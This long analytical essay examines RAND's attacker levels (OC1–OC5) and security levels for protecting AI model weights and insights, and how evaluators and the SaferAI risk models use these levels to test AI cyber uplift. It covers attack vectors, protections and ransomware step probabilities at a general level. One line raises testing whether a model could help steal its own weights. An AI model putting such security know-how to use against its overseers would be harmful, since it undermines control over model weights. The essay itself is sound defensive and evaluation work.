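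The two exercises are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that amateurs had become more dangerous in the meantime. The insights are spread across laptops, documents and conversations, which makes them easier to reach than weights. The scoring also changed. The 2025 experts gave each attack a yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If the conversion reflects the share of experts who answered yes, the score measures agreement more than probability. For example, if 19 of 20 experts considered an attack feasible but each gave it only a 30% chance of success, it would score near the top on the new scale and 2 on the old one.

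A row-by-row comparison might show which scores had changed and whether the changes looked real. The 2026 report cites an appendix for its full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, which means limiting how much any one person or system can reveal.

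## How attacker levels are paired with security levels

Each operational capacity level has a security level (SL) with the same number, so a company that wants to withstand OC3 attackers should aim for SL3. RAND drew up a list of protections for each level, starting from the feasibility scores and adding a good deal of further expert judgement.

### What the definitions claim

| Level | Operations it should withstand | RAND's claim for the system |
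|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | "can likely thwart most" of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | "can likely thwart" them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | "can likely thwart most" of them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

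The claim is much weaker at SL5, where RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would probably stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND also thought that nobody could yet build such a system.

The word "most" appears at SL2, SL4 and SL5 but not at SL1 or SL3, and RAND doesn't explain why. The difference probably matters little, since "likely" already allows for some failures at every level.

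### Outcomes and benchmarks

RAND defines each security level by which attackers the system would stop, so two companies could protect their weights in different ways and both be at SL3. But outsiders can't easily observe which attackers a system would stop, and a company planning its budget needs to know what to buy. RAND therefore describes a benchmark system for each level, listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that level.

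RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expects them to need correction. It made them specific because companies guarding model weights have a lot in common, but warns that a fixed list can distract a security team from its own company's needs. A company that meets the same goals in a slightly different way may still be at a security level, but one that consistently falls short of the level's benchmark probably isn't.

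A company could also complete the whole list and still lose its weights through a single gap. If a researcher leaves a spare copy on a poorly protected server, a thief can take it without getting past the protections around the main copy. Similarly, better software security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes.

### From an attack vector to a security measure

RAND's basic rule is to place a measure against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector.

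Nevo and colleagues give side-channel attacks, such as picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions, a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Protection starts at SL4 because OC4 is the first level with a score above 1. In the SL4 benchmark, the machines that hold the weights don't share a room with untrusted devices, and they are out of sight of windows and away from thin walls that border an untrusted space.

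At SL5, the company also adds noise and time delays to external connections, and makes sure that the model's running time does not depend on the values of its weights. Otherwise, an attacker might learn something about the weights by timing the model's answers.

The rule explains why the SL3 benchmark has no specific protection against side channels, but not why some of that protection first appears at SL5. All these measures address the same vector, so applying the rule literally would put them all at SL4. The experts had to judge how much protection was enough against each attacker.

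Other measures appear later or earlier than the scores suggest. Physical protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material is meant partly to prevent extortion. It appears only at SL5, although extortion already scores 4 at OC3. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 at OC1 and OC2, yet the SL2 benchmark includes guarded data centres. The guards may also help against planted devices, which score 2 even at OC1, and they cost most companies little because standard cloud providers already have them.

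RAND acknowledges that the scores only informed the benchmarks, which it settled by consulting experts repeatedly and looking for reasonable compromises when they disagreed.

The scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 protection, and RAND did not publish a table of each attacker's chances against SL3 or SL4 measures. The claim that an SL3 system would likely stop an OC3 operation is therefore the experts' overall judgement rather than a calculation from the scores.

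The cut-off also leaves some risk uncovered, because attacks below it can still matter in combination. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 at OC3. If a syndicate tried all nine independently and each had a 5% chance of getting it closer to the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 37%. This figure overstates the danger, since few syndicates would attempt a military takeover, and getting closer to the weights is not the same as stealing them.

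### Independent layers

Scoring attack vectors one at a time shows little about how protections work together, so RAND and its experts also considered these interactions and whether a system had defence in depth. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

From SL3 upwards, RAND requires *independent* security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, they count it as a failure of the whole system.

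The SL3 benchmark has two independent layers, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. Two layers give some protection against an attacker who occasionally obtains a zero-day, because if the flaw defeats one layer, the other should still hold. OC4 attackers are likely to have many zero-days, and OC5 attackers can produce new ones quickly, so RAND wants more layers against them. RAND gives no calculation for the doubling at each step, so the numbers are probably best read as rough indications of how much redundancy is needed against each level of attacker.

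### What each level adds

Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The examples here come from RAND's full lists.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login; a log of who accesses the weights; software updates on company devices, normally within two weeks |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys for sensitive work; a break-in test by an outside firm |
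| SL3 | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; a programme to detect and deter insider threats; two independent layers |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network or in specialised secure hardware; no one allowed to work on the system alone; eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice. RAND says that SL1 is not enough for reliable security against any but the most trivial attackers. The main task at SL2 is to apply basic security measures everywhere.

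SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 might keep out a lone professional for weeks and still lose its weights to an employee with legitimate access.

SL3 adds both insiders and crime syndicates to the attackers covered, and its benchmark combines the measures against both, which makes it a large step. To meet the benchmark, a company worried only about outside criminals would also need measures aimed mainly at its own staff, such as extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights.

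Some SL3 measures help against both groups. Under the benchmark, even authorised researchers can't copy the weights file directly. One option is to let them run any code on a secure server but limit how much data leaves it. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. A compressed or partial copy could still be useful to a thief, so RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, copying would still take more than 28 years. The approach could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous enough to need protection.

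The SL3 benchmark also limits the number of people with each kind of access:

- 100 people can run code under an output limit
- 50 can work directly with the weights on an isolated network
- 20 can make copies

At SL4, the company stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. For example, an SL3 company can enforce an output limit in software, and only on some interfaces, while an SL4 company enforces it in hardware on every continuous connection out of the protected area, perhaps with limited-bandwidth cables.

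An SL4 company also needs a larger and more specialised security team than an SL3 company. At SL3, RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger, including one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers. At SL4, it recommends about 100 people, at least ten of them with that experience. The team can veto changes to products and networks that might weaken security, even if the changes matter commercially.

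SL5 would disrupt normal work even more. For example, if an important service went down, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it. The benchmark also depends on secure hardware for running AI models, and that hardware did not exist in 2024. RAND thought that the work needed to defend against the most capable attackers might take around five years, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

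### How much the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless a company cut this number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others considered that unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They were just as divided over limits on output, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

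Experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones contributed most to security. This makes it hard to judge a company that has implemented, say, 80% of the SL3 list, because the missing 20% might be minor or might include the most important measures.

### The extension to algorithmic insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to OC1 to OC5. They also renamed the original security levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights.

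Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the 2024 report's operational capacity definitions, with the same headcounts, budgets and working times, and its general definitions of the security levels. They change the attack vectors and the measures.

Most of the vectors come from the 2024 list of 38, and six are new and specific to insights. One of the six is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen over their shoulder. A few lines on a screen might reveal a valuable training technique, though this would be an impractical way to copy a terabyte of weights. The researchers also rearranged the original list. For example, zero-days at scale no longer has its own entry.

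The new benchmarks emphasise compartmentalisation much more. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to people who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with separate access lists. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired should be able to reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may need living quarters on site.

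The researchers also checked the balance between attack and defence more directly than the 2024 rule did. They asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was and how well it could be mitigated, then compared the two ratings to calculate a "gap score". They used these scores, which still relied on expert opinion, to find levels where protection was too weak or stronger than necessary.

A company can choose different security levels for different assets. The researchers give the example of a company that aims for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Saying that a company "is at level 4" therefore isn't very informative without saying what it is protecting. When RAND moved to a new asset, it could keep its description of an OC4 attacker, but it had to revise its description of a system that could stop one.

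### Security levels as company goals

RAND designed the security levels to fit the safety policies that AI companies were already writing, and offered them as a rough blueprint. Companies have since used them as goals. For example, the 2025 review of company safety policies includes one company's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2".

A promise like this could mean that the company expects to stop most OC2 operations, or that it has implemented most of RAND's SL2 measures. An auditor can check the measures fairly easily, but stopping the attacks is what matters to the public. The phrase "generally aligned" also lets the company skip some measures, and RAND does not rank them by importance.

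SL2 is also a modest goal because it leaves out insiders. A company could fully keep a promise to meet SL2 and still have little protection against a dishonest researcher. A policymaker who wants protection against insiders should ask for SL3, or for SL2 with specific additions.

### Why a breach does not reveal the attacker's level

Breaking into a system at a given security level doesn't prove that an attacker is above the paired OC level. For example, an SL3 system can likely stop OC3 operations, but an attacker who breaks into one is not necessarily at OC4 or above.

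First, "likely" allows for some OC3 operations to succeed, and there may be many more OC3 than OC4 operations. Suppose 200 OC3 operations and 10 OC4 operations target similar SL3 systems in a year. If the systems stop 95% of the OC3 operations, ten succeed. If they stop 40% of the OC4 operations, six succeed. OC3 attackers then account for ten of the 16 breaches, or about 63%.

The breach is still evidence of a stronger attacker. In this example, OC4 operations make up about 5% of the attempts and 38% of the breaches. But RAND's scores are not enough to work out how strong the evidence is, because an investigator also needs to know how many operations of each kind there were and how often each kind succeeds against an SL3 system.

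The system may also never have reached SL3. Its owner might have implemented every measure in the benchmark but configured one badly, or forgotten an old copy of the weights. An OC2 attacker might then get in. After a breach, it can be hard to tell whether the attacker was unusually capable or the defence was weaker than its owner thought.

A failed attack on an SL3 system is ambiguous too, because the attacker could belong to any of the five OC levels. RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system should stop, but does not claim that every stronger attacker would succeed. An SL3 system might stop some OC4 operations, and it would stop nearly all of them if the most optimistic experts were right about the SL3 benchmark.

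## What changes when the scale is used to choose what to test

RAND designed its scale for companies guarding model weights, which pick the strongest attacker they expect to face and build a system to stop it. An evaluator chooses both the attacker to test and the system it should face, and some parts of the scale suit that decision much better than others.

### The case for borrowing the scale

RAND presents the operational capacity levels as a rough way to classify "offensive cyber operations", of which weight theft is only one kind. The definitions cover people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access, all of which also matter to someone stealing medical records. They don't mention model weights, and their closest reference to an AI company is the example of an insider on the research team.

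A classification like this could help evaluators. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveys the twelve AI developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. For offensive cyber risks, five did not describe the attacker at all, and others used terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert actor" could belong to OC3, OC4 or OC5, whose budget ceilings range from $1 million to $1 billion. Specifying an OC level would at least narrow that range.

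According to the paper, results can't be compared unless they specify the attacker. A shared vocabulary lets readers see when two laboratories chose different attackers, without requiring the laboratories to agree on which attacker matters most.

Using one scale for both purposes would also connect two judgements a company has to make about each model: how much it helps attackers, and how well the company guards its weights. Suppose a test showed that a lone professional using the model could do what had previously taken a crime syndicate. A company at SL2 would then have reason to doubt its defences, because the OC2 attackers it had planned for might now use the model against it.

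RAND also expects defenders to adapt the levels to the threat they face, and an evaluator could adjust a test in the same way.

### The strongest attacker or the biggest difference

Since each level includes the capacities of those below it, a company that can stop OC3 operations should also be able to stop OC2 and OC1, so it can plan for the highest level it cares about. But assessing uplift only at the highest level doesn't cover the levels below it.

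Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of breaking into a small firm from 2% to 20%, and an experienced team's chance from 90% to 91%. An evaluator who tests only the team will find almost no effect, although the model has made the amateur ten times as likely to succeed. Testing only amateurs could also miss a benefit to experts, if only an expert can tell which of the model's suggestions are worth trying. Finding no uplift at one level therefore doesn't rule it out at any other.

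*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes Google DeepMind's safety framework, which says that the people likely to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of weight theft at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, where the people a model helps most may not be the people most able to steal it.

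Weak attackers also matter because there can be many of them. If an amateur has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

If an AI model doubles the chance per attempt to 4%, the chance of at least one success rises only from 87% to 98%, but the expected number of successes doubles from two to four. The chance of at least one success matters most when all 100 attackers are after the same set of weights, because one theft is enough. If they are extorting money from 100 different firms, the expected number matters more, because each success adds a victim.

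Real attempts may not be independent. If 100 amateurs use the same AI-written attack on the same software, they might all succeed or all fail. In that extreme case, the expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of any success remains 2%, and a success would mean 100 victims at once.

RAND notes that many attempts make a success more likely, but an OC level doesn't record how many attackers there are. The definitions give rough frequencies for state operations and none for hobbyists or criminals. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how companies should treat uplift spread across many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success.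 An OC level helps an evaluator estimate the chance of success, but the evaluator needs other sources for the other three.

RAND's feasibility scores are also too coarse for choosing what to test. A 2% chance of success and an 18% chance both score 1, so a model could make an attack nine times as likely to succeed without changing its score.

All this is a good argument against testing only the strongest attacker, but a weaker one against the scale itself, because its levels go down to one person with $1,000. An evaluator can test at several levels and report each result separately.

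The lowest level, OC1, does need more detail, though. It covers anyone up to a person with limited professional expertise in security, so it includes both a junior security worker and someone who has never written code. Many company thresholds depend on distinctions within this range. For example, Microsoft separates "low-skilled" from "low-to-medium skilled" attackers. An evaluator who wants to know which of these groups a model helps will have to divide OC1 further.

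### Attackers who want something other than weights

RAND's report is about keeping weights secret. It leaves out attacks on a model's integrity (altering the model) and availability (stopping its owner from using it). But many attackers don't need to steal a secret. A ransomware gang encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key, a fraudster gets someone to send money to the wrong account, and a saboteur tries to stop a system from working.

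These attacks involve steps that a weight thief can skip. A ransomware gang has to find and disable backups, encrypt enough machines to stop the victim's business, and collect the ransom without getting caught. Someone who wants to take a website offline can flood it with traffic without breaking in. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of whether a model can write code for encrypting files or for flooding a service. Meta has a separate cyber threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which may not require breaking into a computer.

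A defence against theft can make sabotage easier. RAND's benchmarks restrict and monitor copies of the weights because each copy gives a thief another opportunity, but a company needs spare copies to recover if an attacker destroys the weights. RAND includes backup and recovery tools at SL1, and its overviews of the SL2 and SL3 benchmarks add no further backup measures. A company could therefore move from SL1 to SL3 and become much harder to steal from without becoming much better at restoring a wiped server.

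The victim may also be very different from the average technology company that RAND assumed in its scores. A ransomware gang might attack a hospital that runs medical equipment on software nobody updates any more. A saboteur might attack a power station, where the important machines are not office computers. The scores could be too low for the hospital and too high for a well-guarded bank.

How much attackers will spend depends on what they stand to gain. An OC3 group of ten criminals might pay $500,000 for a zero-day to steal weights that cost $100 million to train, but it would not pay that much to extort $200,000 from a dental practice unless it could use the same flaw against many other victims. The group's chance of using a zero-day successfully therefore differs between the two targets.

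Still, many of these crimes start the same way as weight theft. The attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or exploits outdated software, then gains access to more of the network. RAND's list of attack vectors covers these steps well, so it can help an evaluator plan the first half of a ransomware test, but the evaluator will need another source for the rest.

The definitions transfer better, since ten professionals with $1 million have the same resources whatever their goal. But they may not include everything the attackers need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. RAND's budget covers the operation but not what comes afterwards. A ransomware gang similarly needs a way to launder its payments, so an evaluator should specify these later needs separately.

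### What a software test cannot show

Of the eight attacks that first become feasible at OC4, six involve physical access, people or side channels. A model in a cyber range can't get a spy hired or break into a building, so even a perfect result there would not show that the model could do everything an OC4 operation can.

But states are also better than syndicates at ordinary hacking. In the table by Nevo and colleagues, the scores rise by 30 points in total between OC3 and OC4:

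| Type of attack vector | Number of vectors | Rise in total score from OC3 to OC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital attacks | 15 | 12 |
| Physical access and human intelligence | 12 | 10 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 3 |
| Unusual ways of reaching data or networks | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 |

Adding scores like this is crude, since the experts gave only rough estimates, but it suggests that a large part of the gap is in skills that a software test can at least partly measure. The biggest increases among the ordinary digital attacks are for having zero-days at scale (from 2 to 4) and finding poorly protected copies of sensitive data (from 3 to 5).

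If a model reliably found large numbers of new, exploitable flaws, an evaluator could say that it had one ability RAND's experts associated mainly with states. Calling the model an OC4 attacker on that evidence would be misleading, but the finding would still be important.

Some attacks on people can be tested too. The Forum describes phishing simulations that measure whether a model can persuade someone to open a malicious attachment or reveal sensitive information. These simulations are still far from measuring whether a model could persuade an employee, over several months, to spy for a foreign government.

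The missing physical and human abilities matter less if the evaluator assumes that an OC4 team is *using* the model. The team already has its own human agents and wiretaps, so a test only has to show whether the model improves the hacking. Whether the model can replace some of the team's people or money is a separate question. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI tools than weaker attackers do, but could cause the most harm.

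### One level, several attackers

"We tested at OC3" could describe two different tests. An evaluator could represent a crime syndicate by recruiting experienced security professionals and giving them good tools but no access to the target. Representing an insider would mean recruiting people with little security training who are given valid logins and some knowledge of the organisation.

Suppose the model raises the insiders' success rate from 10% to 40%, perhaps by explaining how to get files past a monitoring system, but raises the professionals' rate only from 50% to 52%. If the evaluator tested equal numbers of each and reported an average uplift of 16 percentage points at OC3, the figure would be far too low for the insiders and far too high for the professionals.

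The definition already describes the two attackers separately, so an evaluator can easily fix this by writing "OC3, outside group" or "OC3, insider". RAND makes a similar distinction in its advice on testing an SL3 system. It recommends that the red team, a group hired to attack the system and find its weaknesses, test insider threats and have expanded access for some of its work.

OC1 and OC2 also cover more than one kind of attacker. A hobbyist and an expert who isn't trying very hard may need different help from a model, so the evaluator should specify who is taking part.

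Recruiting enough people is a harder problem. A controlled trial might have 20 attacking teams with the model and 20 without it. At OC2, where a team is one person, that trial would need 40 people for several weeks. With the same number of teams, it would need 400 experienced professionals for several months at OC3 and 4,000 specialists for a year at OC4.

Evaluators can therefore recreate OC1 and perhaps OC2 with real people, but for higher levels they will usually have to use smaller teams, expert estimates or a model working alone. These can all be useful, but their report should make clear that "OC3" refers to the attacker the evaluators had in mind, not the people they tested.

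### Keeping the definitions and replacing the scores

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to algorithmic insights instead of weights, they kept the definitions but asked experts for new ratings. We would expect this if the definitions carry over to new uses but the feasibility scores don't.

An overheard conversation can't contain a model's weights, but it might contain a whole training technique. Eavesdropping therefore achieves much more when the attacker is after techniques instead of weights, even if the attacker is no better at it.

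This was a fairly easy test of the definitions, though, because RAND wrote both reports and both are about stealing secrets from frontier AI companies. Applying the definitions to ransomware attacks on hospitals would be a bigger change. The entries for people, skill, time and money should still apply, but an evaluator would have to describe the attacker's access again for each victim. There would also be less reason to group insiders with syndicates, which RAND did because of the cost of defending against them.

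An evaluator who wanted feasibility scores for ransomware would have to repeat the expert exercise with different questions. These might define success as encrypting enough computers to make a hospital cancel operations for a day. The experts would need a description of the hospital's software, staff and backups. They should give percentages instead of choosing from five broad bands, so that an increase from 2% to 18% would be visible.

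They would also have to make two estimates, one with the model and one without it, because uplift is the difference between them. RAND gives only one estimate for each level, and its scoring rules don't specify whether the attacker uses AI. Murray and colleagues start with attackers who make little or no use of AI as a baseline.

The old scores could still help an evaluator choose what to test. For example, Nevo and colleagues rate a syndicate as much more likely than a lone professional to find and exploit individual zero-days, so a model that let a lone professional match a syndicate at this would be a major change. The evaluator still needs a control group to measure such a change.

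### Security levels as specifications for a test system

An evaluator can't build an "SL3 target" from the definition alone, and would have to test the system against OC3 attackers to know whether it qualified. RAND's benchmark is more useful than the definition because it lists protections.

Many of the SL2 protections are fairly easy to reproduce in a cyber range. The evaluator can encrypt disks and network traffic, require hardware security keys, install email security tools, separate the guest network from the work network and log sensitive activity. Others depend on people or buildings. These include guarded data centres, regular staff training, plans for rapid incident response and qualified security staff available at all times.

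A cyber range without defenders could have every technical measure on the SL2 list and still fall well short of SL2, because an attacker who sets off an alarm faces no consequences. The range also needs employees, or at least convincing simulations of them, who might open a phishing email or refuse a suspicious request for a password.

An SL3 range would be much harder to build. RAND's additions at this level include:

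- continuous automated checks for unusual behaviour, with people also monitoring sensitive activity
- honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them
- checks on the security of suppliers
- two independent security layers

Software can provide the decoys and automated checks, but the monitoring needs a security team. RAND expects that team to have more capacity than at SL2 and some experience with advanced persistent threats. Evaluators would also have to test each of the independent layers separately, by giving the attacker a way past the other. If they only run complete attacks from the outside, a strong first layer could stop every attack before it reaches the second, and evaluators wouldn't find out that the second layer doesn't work.

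The higher benchmarks are also more specific to AI companies. In RAND's overview lists, weight security and model resilience account for five of the 26 measures at SL1, ten of the 40 new measures at SL2 and 19 of the 40 new measures at SL3. Some of these, such as guards at a data centre, would help any organisation, but others, such as interfaces that make weights hard to copy and limits on how many times a user can query the model, would make no sense in a simulated hospital.

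SL2 is therefore the easiest level to adapt for a general test. An SL3 range is worth building to test whether an AI model could help someone steal weights, including its own. To test for ransomware or sabotage, an evaluator would need to replace many of the weight protections with measures such as isolated backups and a practised recovery plan.

None of the six companies whose thresholds the Forum collected uses a RAND security level to specify its target. Meta's target, a corporate-scale network with full patching and multi-factor login, comes closest to something an engineer could build. The SL1 benchmark already includes multi-factor login, though full patching is stricter than SL1 requires. Meta's two examples don't specify whether anyone is monitoring the network or what happens after an alarm.

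A RAND level could supply some of these details. An evaluator might describe a range as having "the SL2 technical measures, with no physical security and two defenders during working hours", and list any other omissions. This description would be more honest than calling the range an SL2 system, and it would let another team build a similar one.

The evaluator doesn't have to keep RAND's pairs of attackers and systems. RAND matched SL3 with OC3 so that the attacker would usually fail, which is good for a company but can make uplift hard to measure. Suppose one of 20 OC3 teams breaks into an SL3 range without the model. If the model doubles the success rate, two of the 20 teams using it should get in, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The evaluator would have more to compare after counting the steps each team completed or repeating the trial on a weaker system.

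## How one set of risk models uses the levels to choose attack scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, used all five of RAND's attacker levels to estimate how much AI could add to the economic damage from computer crime and state hacking. Its report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains nine risk models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. The work is not fully independent of RAND, because one author works there and another, Asher Brass Gershovich, is the first author of RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

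### From attacker levels to nine scenarios

The researchers began with five ways attacks differ: the attacker, the target, the method, the attacker's intent and the target's defences. They kept the first three, because the type of target largely determines the defences, and the attacker and method together usually indicate the intent. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues recommend using established categories where they exist, so that other teams can reproduce the choice. The researchers therefore used RAND's levels to categorise attackers.

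For targets, the researchers sorted the US and British governments' lists of critical sectors into four groups:

- organisations with a lot of money or data, such as banks and hospitals
- organisations that interest spies, such as defence companies
- infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, such as power and water
- transport and emergency services

To choose attack methods, the modelers started from a list based on real attempts to use AI in attacks. Some entries, such as phishing, were only one step of an attack, so the modelers worked with security experts to describe complete attacks.

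Five attacker levels and four target groups make 20 pairs, even before adding methods. The researchers favoured scenarios that had been common in the past. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and near-duplicates. They also kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Nine remained:

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
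| OC1 | Small and medium-sized companies, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Buying stolen logins, copying data and threatening to publish it |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
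| OC3 | A company with 75–250 employees | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in a public web application |
| OC3 | A company with many hundreds to a few thousand employees | The same ransomware attack |
| OC4 | A regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Moving from the office network to the control systems and cutting the power |
| OC4 | An electricity company with 7–9 million customers in several states | The same kind of sabotage |
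| OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The researchers chose scenarios where they expected uplift, so finding uplift in most of them is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general. They also removed amateur attacks on infrastructure, which made the list more realistic for a world without AI but excluded a case where AI might make the biggest difference.

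The nine scenarios cover only five of the 20 pairs, and none involves transport or emergency services. Each attacker level appears with only one group of targets. If AI adds more damage at OC1 than at OC4, this could be because AI helps amateurs more, or because it helps more with attacks involving invoices than with attacks on power stations.

The researchers made much less use of RAND's security levels. They described the ransomware targets with a US Department of Energy scale of cybersecurity maturity, which has three levels. The smaller company has reached level 1 in every area and level 2 in some, and the larger one is a level higher throughout. The researchers gave RAND ratings only to the electricity companies. The regional one is at about SL3 or just below, and the larger one is between upper SL3 and lower SL4. The comparison is loose because RAND's SL3 benchmark includes many protections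 for model weights. By these ratings, the OC4 attackers face systems that RAND would not expect to stop them reliably, which suits a study of the damage from successful attacks.

### Turning operations into attackers

RAND's levels rank operations, but the SaferAI researchers wanted to count attackers and estimate how often each one attacks, so they define an OC3 actor as one that would perform at most OC3 operations. They say that RAND's scale "easily maps onto the type of actor".

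Under this definition, a gang's OC level is the highest level of attack it can make, so an OC3 gang that makes an easier OC2 attack is still an OC3 gang. But the definition doesn't specify how much effort the gang puts into the attacks in the scenario, which is what an OC level originally measured.

In the small-company ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million makes 200 attempts a year. The researchers estimate that an average attempt takes about five person-days, because many fail quickly, and that a complete successful attack takes about ten. Even if the gang spent its whole $1 million in a year, it would average only $5,000 per attempt. By contrast, RAND's OC3 definition allows ten people several months and $1 million for a single operation.

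Each attempt is therefore within RAND's OC2 limits for people, time and money. The gang's skill and infrastructure may exceed OC2, but the scenario describes the attacks as opportunistic, and RAND classes untargeted attacks by capable groups as OC2. The "OC3" in the scenario's name refers to the gang, though most of its operations are closer to OC2. Giving ten professionals several months to attack one company would not reproduce the scenario.

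The definition also works poorly for states, because a government that runs even one OC5 operation is an OC5 actor. None of its hundred or more standard operations could then come from an OC4 actor. This problem is avoided if the actor is a particular unit rather than the whole government, and the OC5 scenario does specify a state's top-priority cyber unit.

One of the examples for the OC2 phishing scenario, Midnight Blizzard, is harder to explain. This is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of its mass phishing campaigns might well be a modest operation, but the group itself is not an individual or tiny gang with $10,000. The researchers may have meant the example only to illustrate the method.

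### What the level contributes to the risk formula

The researchers calculate the risk of each scenario from four factors:

**expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of operations per year, so the researchers could have kept RAND's unit and estimated that number directly. Estimating the factors separately lets them distinguish between AI leading new people to take up this kind of crime and AI leading existing criminals to attack more often.

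Their most detailed published example is the attack on a company with 75–250 employees. The gang breaks in through a known flaw that the company has not fixed, copies its data and encrypts its files. It then demands money to unlock the files and to keep the data private. The gang is an "affiliate", which means it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group. In this baseline scenario, the attackers get no significant help from AI.

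To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers start with about 700 affiliates. They assume that about 200 are OC3 groups of around ten people, that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, and that 40% of those use both forms of extortion. That leaves 32 gangs. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, which reduces the estimate to roughly ten. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from one to 40.

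To estimate how often a gang attacks, the researchers assume that six of its ten members work on attacks while the others maintain tools and infrastructure. If each attempt takes five person-days, the six could make six attempts a week. The researchers halve this to allow for poor coordination, which gives about 150 attempts a year. Two other methods give 350 and 400. The researchers settle on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

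For the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that RAND chose not to organise its list around. They include a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The final column here multiplies their most likely values:

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 30% |
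| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 21% |
| Finding the important systems and data | 85% | 18% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 12% |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 10% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 9% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 8% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 6% |
| Getting the ransom paid | 30% | 2% |

Multiplying these figures is valid, unlike multiplying RAND's feasibility scores, because each figure is the chance of completing a step after succeeding at the previous one.

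If ten gangs each made 200 attempts a year, about 128 of the 2,000 attempts would succeed technically, and about 38 victims would pay. If the ransoms averaged $100,000, as the gangs hope, they would total $3.8 million. Victims' recovery costs would add to the damage. The researchers' total would also differ because they sample from each factor's full range instead of multiplying the most likely values.

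RAND's definition of OC3 contributes less to these numbers than the scenario's name suggests:

| Factor | What the OC3 label contributes | What else the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | The size of gang to count | Data on affiliates, their victims and their methods |
| Attempts per gang | Ten people's working time | The time each attack takes, and past cases |
| Probability of success | A general idea of the gang's skill | The victim's security software, network and staffing |
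| Damage per success | Very little | The victim's revenue, past ransoms and recovery costs |

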